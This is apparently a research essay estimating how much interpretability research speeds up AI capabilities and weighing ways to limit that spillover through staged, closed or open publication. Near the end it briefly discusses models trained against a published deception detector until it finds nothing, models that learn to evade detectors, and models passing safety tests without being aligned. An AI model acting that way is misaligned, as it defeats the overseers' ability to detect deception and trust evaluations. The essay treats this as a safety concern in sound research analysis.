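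Reinforcement learning is another large source of gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's figures that nearly all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after the initial training. Interpretability's best-documented contributions are to architectures, so they probably added little to these gains. Using features as rewards could change that, but Goodfire first demonstrated this only in 2026, on a small model.

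The innovations that developers of open models publish are further evidence that the true contribution of interpretability is probably far below the ceiling. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists some of them, including training data that a language model has rephrased, a new schedule for the learning rate, and rewards that follow fixed rules. It attributes a twofold gain in efficiency to another, the Muon optimizer (an optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training). Engineers could have found all of these through ordinary experiments.

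### From a share to a speed-up

Let a be the fraction of yearly capability growth that comes from better methods. Let f be interpretability's counterfactual share of those methods, the part that nobody would have found that year without it. Without interpretability, growth would be smaller by the fraction a·f, so interpretability makes progress faster by

r = a·f/(1 − a·f)

With Ho and colleagues' central figures, a is 0.30/0.55. If f is 2%, interpretability adds 0.006 units a year. Capability grew by 0.55 units with it and would have grown by 0.544 without it, a speed-up of 1.1%. That is slightly more than Christiano's upper limit of 1% for all safety research. Over the range of values for a, an f of 2% gives a speed-up of 0.4% to 1.9%.

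The definition of interpretability makes a much bigger difference. The shares in this table are assumptions, except that the last takes Potts's claim literally.

| What counts | Examples | Share of algorithmic progress f | Speed-up r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits and features | Recall tests, activation probes | 2% | 1.1% |
| All study of networks' internals | Also positional encodings, register tokens | 10% | 5.8% |
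| All analysis of networks | Also Chinchilla, engineers' own diagnoses | 100% | 120% |

Two people could therefore agree about every case and still differ a hundredfold on the total.

Even 2% may be too high for the narrow count. Kimi K3 is one of the clearest cases of a leading model that benefited from a test with roots in interpretability, in this case a test of recall. If K3's new attention layer provided a fifth of its efficiency gain over K2, and a tenth of the credit for that layer goes to the recall test, interpretability's share of the gain would be 2%. Most leading models have no such visible connection. In the illustrative hard world, a speed-up of about 3.4% cancelled the benefit of the research, and interpretability's share would have to be about 6% to produce it. The published cases suggest a share well below that for circuits and features, but not for everything that involves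 looking inside a network.

Estimates of the time engineers save with interpretability tools need a similar correction. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI assistance made engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Progress sped up less because engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need computing power, and algorithms are only one source of progress. So if an interpretability tool halves the time it takes to find a fault, its effect on when dangerous AI arrives will be far smaller.

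### One large discovery

A steady 2% share describes a field that contributes a little every year. The effect might instead come mostly from one discovery that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a full explanation of superposition leads to a design that needs only a tenth of the computation to train. With Ho and colleagues' value for k, this would raise capability by

0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units

or more than eight months of progress at the recent rate. If the chance of such a discovery is 2% a year, it brings dangerous AI forward by an average of about five days for each year of research. The steady 2% share brings it forward by about four days a year, so the rare discovery would more than double the expected spillover.

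If interpretability research has a 2% chance each year of leading to a design that greatly advances capabilities, there is an 82% chance that ten years pass without one. A historian looking back on those years would find only small contributions and might conclude that the research was harmless. The spillover estimate assumes that no one else would soon have found the same design.

Researchers who run small experiments can also overlook a large discovery. Many improvements are scale-dependent: they do little in small models but help more as training uses more computation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Academic researchers usually have to work near the lower figure. If they find such a change through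 an interpretability paper, they may test it, see a gain of 10% and move on, while a company that can afford a larger experiment discovers the larger gain.

### Missing records and weak tools

Outsiders would have trouble spotting a large discovery even after a company had used it. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. Unless the small sample of code is misleading, OpenAI had evidently changed how it trains its models. Outsiders can't tell from the curve alone whether the cause was more computation, better data, a new architecture or an insight from OpenAI's interpretability researchers.

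Companies have good commercial reasons not to explain how they improved their AI systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how fast its research was going. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. The methods behind the largest recent gains are probably among the things companies most want to hide.

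Secrecy keeps some uses of interpretability out of the published record, but the record also favours successes. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial reason to publicise what works. Academics who try to improve a model with an interpretability method and fail usually don't write a paper about it. A count of published successes could therefore exaggerate how often the methods work and still miss the most important use, which may be secret.

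Even a complete record of past spillover would be hard to project forward. Mosbach and colleagues warn that their results can't show the impact of today's research, because papers take time to have an effect. Many of their respondents complained that interpretability lacked practical uses. That could be because understanding a network is a poor way to improve it, or because the tools of the time were too weak to provide much understanding. If the tools were too weak, interpretability methods should beat good alternatives more often as the tools improve. The 2026 comparisons don't settle this, because probes clearly beat the alternative at judging corrections but not at cutting reasoning short.

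### AI systems that use the findings

Human engineers follow up only some of the ideas they read about. AI agents could follow up far more, perhaps by reading each new interpretability paper on the day it appears and testing its ideas. Findings that had no effect in 2023 because nobody had time for them might then be useful.

Some evidence from 2026 indicates that AI is already speeding up AI research, though the amount is disputed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half, because a company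 whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer suggests that AI assistance may have had little to do with the speedup in AI progress. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. This would explain why each company's progress sped up only once, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI agents, whose help METR could observe more directly.

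None of this work measures whether agents make more use of interpretability. A formula that Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt suggests how they might:

progress in methods ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Doubling labour, human or AI, speeds up progress by only 46% if computing power stays the same. As agents make labour plentiful, experiments become the scarce resource, so anything that saves experiments becomes more valuable. A test of recall that needs little computing power saves them by ruling out bad designs before anyone trains a large model. If such tests cut the computing power needed for every experiment by 10%, progress in methods would be about 5% faster. The actual effect must be much smaller, because tests of recall matter only for some experiments. Still, the example shows why interpretability could become more useful to companies with thousands of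 agents and not enough chips.

AI agents may also reduce the share of capabilities progress that comes from interpretability. They can try huge numbers of small changes without understanding any of them, and may find a good design by trial and error soon after an interpretability researcher would have found it by analysis. The researcher's insight would then bring the improvement forward by less time. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If most of these come from agents running experiments, interpretability could produce more improvements each year than it does now and still account for a smaller fraction of progress.

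### Records and experiments that would narrow the range

The companies have begun to publish more internal data. Kaplan answered OpenAI's data with Anthropic's own curve and said that laboratories rarely share such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. These disclosures would help outsiders estimate how fast capabilities are growing and how much AI contributes. They don't show where the ideas behind that growth come from, so *f* remains almost as uncertain as before.

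An ablation study, in which engineers remove one change at a time and measure the loss, could supply part of the answer. For each important method in a leading model, a company would report the gain in efficiency at several scales, say 10²¹, 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, since the gain at the smallest scale might not predict the gain at the largest. It would also have to measure the combined gain, because two changes that each save 20% alone may save less than 36% together. Davidson has called on companies to publish data on algorithmic progress to help settle whether AI could rapidly improve itself, and some of the same experiments would help here.

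An ablation measures how much a method helps, but not where the idea for it came from. To trace that, engineers would need to record, when they adopt a method, what suggested it and which alternatives they were considering. Years later, their memories are unreliable and a paper's citations may not show the connection. These records would not prove what would have happened otherwise, but they would distinguish methods that began with a finding about a network's internals from methods that engineers only later explained that way.

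Companies could test the value of interpretability tools more directly. A company with 40 similar faults could randomly assign half to engineers with the tools and half to engineers without them, then compare the time and computing power each fault took. Researchers could run a larger version with AI agents by giving two groups the same budget to design a better attention layer, but letting only one group use interpretability tools and recent interpretability papers. The difference between the groups' results would roughly measure interpretability's counterfactual contribution. It would be an underestimate if the agents without access had already learned older findings in training, so the experiment would work best with findings too recent to be in their training data.

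Publishing a full log of this kind would help competitors and could cause more spillover than the log measured. METR's arrangement with Anthropic suggests a way to avoid this, since METR saw the evidence and published its main conclusions while keeping the details secret. An assessor with similar access could review a company's records and publish a single range, for example that interpretability accounted for between 1% and 3% of the year's efficiency gains.

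## Limiting the spillover by choice of research and publication

Researchers have to decide what to study and publish before anyone can measure the spillover, and they can't undo publication afterward. Suppose a researcher works out how networks pack many features into few neurons. Auditors could use this to separate a sign of deception from the unrelated features that share its neurons, but engineers could also use it to design networks that need perhaps a tenth of the computation.

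### Releasing a finding in stages

A researcher can share a finding with some people without making it public. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) describe four stages of release, each with a larger audience than the last.

| Stage | Who reads it | What the author gains |
|---|---|---|
| Private document | A few people she trusts to keep it confidential, rarely newcomers | Help with the research |
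| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Anyone, but a large share care about alignment | Wider comment from alignment researchers |
| Public preprint | Academics, who mostly ignore blog posts | Academic credit |
| Leading conference | The largest and most mixed audience | Reputation, and recruits to the field |

The stages can leak into each other. One of Nanda's forum posts spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

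How widely a finding should be shared depends on its type. Hobbhahn and Chan consider foundational insights the riskiest, because they can change how engineers design or train networks. They think probes carry less risk, and that a paper reporting one more circuit carries very little. Under this ranking, the work on induction heads would have counted as risky because it was about how transformers function in general, and our researcher would start with a private document. But Hobbhahn and Chan also think a method for separating packed features is less likely to help capabilities than a deep explanation of why transformers pack them. She might therefore publish a tool that works on one trained model and keep the explanation private for longer.

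They also warn that someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

The numbers from the earlier model show what is at stake. Suppose her finding has a fifth of the safety benefit assumed there for the whole research programme, and publishing it brings dangerous AI one month closer. If she shares it only with trusted readers, suppose it does half as much for safety but brings dangerous AI only 0.2 months closer. The net effects, in percentage points, are then:

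| World | Publish to everyone | Share with trusted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.2 − 0.05 = +0.15 | 0.1 − 0.01 = +0.09 |
| Intermediate | 1.2 − 0.5 = +0.7 | 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5 |
| Hard | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |

Someone who gives these worlds probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% should publish, because the expected gain is 0.34 points, compared with 0.28 from sharing the finding only with trusted readers. A pessimist who gives them 5%, 15% and 80% should share it only with trusted readers, because the expected gain is 0.08 points, compared with a loss of 0.13 from publishing. Two careful people could therefore disagree about publishing the same paper even if they agreed on how much it would help engineers.

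### A closed network

Soares would make the trusted circle much larger. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he proposes a network of people from many organisations who share their findings freely with each other and commit not to use them to advance capabilities. Our researcher would share all findings, but only within the network. Soares accepts that this would slow research down.

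A commenter under his post suggested working openly until the results start to look serious, and from then on only with people who have signed non-disclosure agreements or given their word. The plan included a central list of trusted people and a forum off the public internet. Lucius Bushnaq wanted organisations to start building such arrangements early, because setting them up late would take time when it was most needed.

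It is unclear how the network would operate. James Payor, another supporter of closed research, was mostly thinking of a single research group. For independent researchers, he wondered about a private preprint site where authors would choose their readers, who would sign a promise not to use the work to advance capabilities, but he said he couldn't picture this working.

Even honest members would find the promise hard to keep. A researcher who learns why networks pack features can't forget it when she next designs one, and she may change jobs. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, is confident that many young alignment researchers choose mechanistic interpretability partly because it qualifies them for ordinary machine-learning jobs. A non-disclosure agreement can't easily stop researchers from using the intuitions they gained from a secret, even though it can stop them from repeating the secret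 itself.

Another commenter under Soares's post worried that people who fear misalignment would keep their insights private, while people who expect capable AI to be aligned automatically would go on sharing theirs. The fastest progress might then come from the least worried teams.

### Choosing a different project

Nanda thinks the choice of project matters more than secrecy. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He wants the field to admire rigorous understanding of models, and would be sad if researchers gained status mainly by making models better. A forum commenter argued that such norms matter because a whole field's publishing habits could have a large effect on capabilities, even though almost no individual does.

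Nanda would still want our researcher to study how networks pack features. He called this one of the biggest open problems in mechanistic interpretability and "well worth the capabilities externalities". He mostly wants to publish good interpretability work and make it easy for others to build on, and he thinks trying to trace every indirect effect leads to paralysis. But he thinks researchers should ask whether a result would directly help capabilities work without improving anyone's understanding of models. Our researcher's explanation passes this test because it improves understanding, even if it also makes networks much cheaper to train.

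Nanda's preferred culture also values being able to steer models, which is harder to separate from making them better. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes judging interpretability by whether it can make training produce the desired results. This would show whether the tools work, but it would also give researchers a target to optimize, and many of the results developers want are capabilities.

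Garrett Baker objected to broad exploration of how networks function and wanted researchers to study models' values instead. Our researcher might then ask how a model represents its goals and what changes them, rather than how networks pack features in general. She has already made the general discovery, but she would publish only the results that bear on values. Baker was especially worried about research that locates optimisation algorithms inside networks, and would prefer to share those findings only with alignment teams at the leading companies and a trusted group outside them.

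This would give engineers much less material to use, but it might also leave out something needed for safety. One commenter replied to Baker that broad research is more likely to help with problems nobody knew existed. A model's goals may also share neurons with many other features, and a researcher would then need to understand how the features share them before she could study the goals reliably. Activation addition shows that researchers can sometimes manage without that understanding.

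Research on a safety-related topic can also have spillover. Another commenter worried about research on when language models show awareness of their situation, because someone could use that research to make models more aware.

Stephen Casper, whom Hobbhahn and Chan also consulted, pointed out that many methods for making networks easier to interpret make them perform worse. He thought it especially important to publish those methods. He also thought that it was often better not to do work that is too risky to publish, and that anyone who did it should have no financial stake in the results.

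### Tools that improve through use

In a comment on Soares's post, 1a3orn argues that secrecy does the most harm if interpretability advances through software that many people use, and says they would accept a six-month acceleration in return for such tools. 1a3orn thinks people underestimate this harm because they imagine one great insight solving interpretability. A small group could keep an insight to itself without much loss, but it couldn't easily produce a reliable package for everyone who uses PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks.

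1a3orn would presumably want our researcher to release her finding as software. Her deception detector might work on the three models she tried and fail on a fourth. Thousands of users would probably discover this much sooner than a network of 50 people.

1a3orn was imagining the world five years ahead. If capabilities had by then reached the level they would otherwise have reached in five and a half years, progress would have been 10% faster, about nine times the 1.1% speed-up that a 2% share of algorithmic progress would imply. 1a3orn was therefore willing to accept a much larger speed-up than research on circuits and features has probably caused so far.

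On the illustrative numbers used earlier, a six-month speedup in capabilities subtracts 0.3 points in the easy world and 3 points in the intermediate and hard worlds. The research was assumed to add 1 point in the easy world, 6 in the intermediate and 1 in the hard, so it is a net gain in the first two and a net loss in the hard one. Tools that everyone used might add more than 1 point even in the hard world. But one reply to this argument was that someone could build AGI out of well-understood parts and still not understand the AGI.

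A company can release only part of a tool. When Goodfire launched Ember, a product for adjusting a model's features, in 2024, it removed features connected with dangerous content and malicious behaviour, though safety researchers could ask for access to them. This makes misuse harder, but it wouldn't keep engineers from learning a general principle from the rest of the tool.

### Newcomers and outside checks

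Private documents rarely reach people without connections. Hobbhahn and Chan note that newcomers and academics also need publications to get noticed, and that published work draws people into the field. Payor would instead recruit through invitation-only workshops. He didn't want interpretability to seek prestige among capabilities researchers, who would give the most credit to work that helped them. Nanda, by contrast, considers it a gain when a capabilities researcher moves into interpretability. He also thinks newcomers worry far too much about spillover, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce a dangerous discovery.

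Withholding research makes it harder to check claims about safety. If a company announced that its model had passed a secret deception test, outsiders couldn't tell whether the test worked. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the study of how people might lose control of AI is still too immature for auditors to rely on agreed methods. It is hard to tell whether a model scores well on safety tests because it is aligned or because training taught it to do well on them. Researchers need to examine the evidence themselves to settle such questions.

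However, Hobbhahn and Chan point out that a company could train its models against a published deception detector until the detector found nothing. Our researcher could publish her general method but share some of the detectors built with it only with an outside assessor. Goodfire suggests a similar division, using interpretability methods that take little compute for training and different, more thorough ones for testing. It acknowledges that this offers less protection if all the methods rely on the same principle, such as superposition. If every tool were based on her finding, a model that learned to evade one might evade the others too.

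### What laboratories publish and withhold

Google DeepMind has tightened its publication rules, mainly for commercial reasons. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), quoting the Financial Times, reports that the company delays "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and that researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the original transformer papers today. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company also held back work that showed its own models performing worse or revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

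An embargo of this kind limits spillover to competitors but not within the company. If our researcher worked at Google and her finding counted as strategic, Google's engineers could start designing a cheaper network at once while everyone else waited six months. The delay could reduce the danger if Google used its lead to be careful, but it would also keep a better deception detector from other companies during that time.

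Anthropic said in 2023 that it had focused on releasing a steady stream of safety research. When Olah was asked at the time whether the company should keep more interpretability work private, he answered that it treated no research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighed each release's safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and had a formal review for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considered safe, so outsiders can't judge how strict the policy is.

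Case-by-case review can also hold up harmless work. A later critic complained that Anthropic's large safety team had published only about five papers that year. Someone replied that they had heard the company had too few people with enough knowledge and discretion to do the reviews.

Withholding a paper from publication also does not keep it from Anthropic's own capabilities staff. One forum commenter guessed that the interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company. Another thought the team should be judged by its own aims, which did not include advancing capabilities. Whatever the team's aims, its findings stay out of the next model only if the company restricts who can read them internally. Baker's suggestion to share some findings only with alignment teams would require such a restriction, and the people enforcing it would work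 for a company that could profit from lifting it.

Goodfire withholds some methods for both commercial and safety reasons. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution interview from March 2026, Dan Balsam of Goodfire says the company wants to develop its methods in public as far as possible. He says it described its work on hallucinations in enough detail for others to follow. His colleague Tom McGrath explains that if the company published everything except the last step and then found that step was dangerous, it would be too late to take back the rest.

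Goodfire's methods would help developers control what a model learns, but they could also have a large spillover by making training much more efficient. Goodfire wants to see what a model would learn from each training example and choose which of those lessons it keeps. For instance, a model trained on arithmetic in pirate-speak could learn the arithmetic without learning to talk like a pirate. McGrath hopes that models will eventually need far fewer examples, and imagines one example replacing 100. For now, he wouldn't use the techniques on a frontier model, because they might undermine plans to use interpretability as an independent test.

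Goodfire still publishes a lot. In June 2026 it released a monitor that detects when models are aware of being evaluated, which Hobbhahn and Chan would probably consider fairly safe. That month it also released a study of why larger models learn more, which is closer to a foundational insight.

Some interpretability research may have to start in private because outsiders don't have the models. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies think some unreleased models are too dangerous to release. Only people with access to such a model can look for deception inside it, so the company decides who hears about the results.

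### Opening all research instead

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes the opposite of a closed network. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the group's Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China to regulate advanced AI together. Everyone could see whatever any AI researcher could see, including training code and network designs. If one party disliked what another was doing, they would discuss it and might agree to ban it.

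Under Plan A, our researcher would share her whole explanation, and auditors everywhere could use it. Engineers would also see how to build a cheaper network, but the governments could forbid them to train it. Without an enforceable agreement, she would be giving companies the same design, and nobody could stop them from using it.
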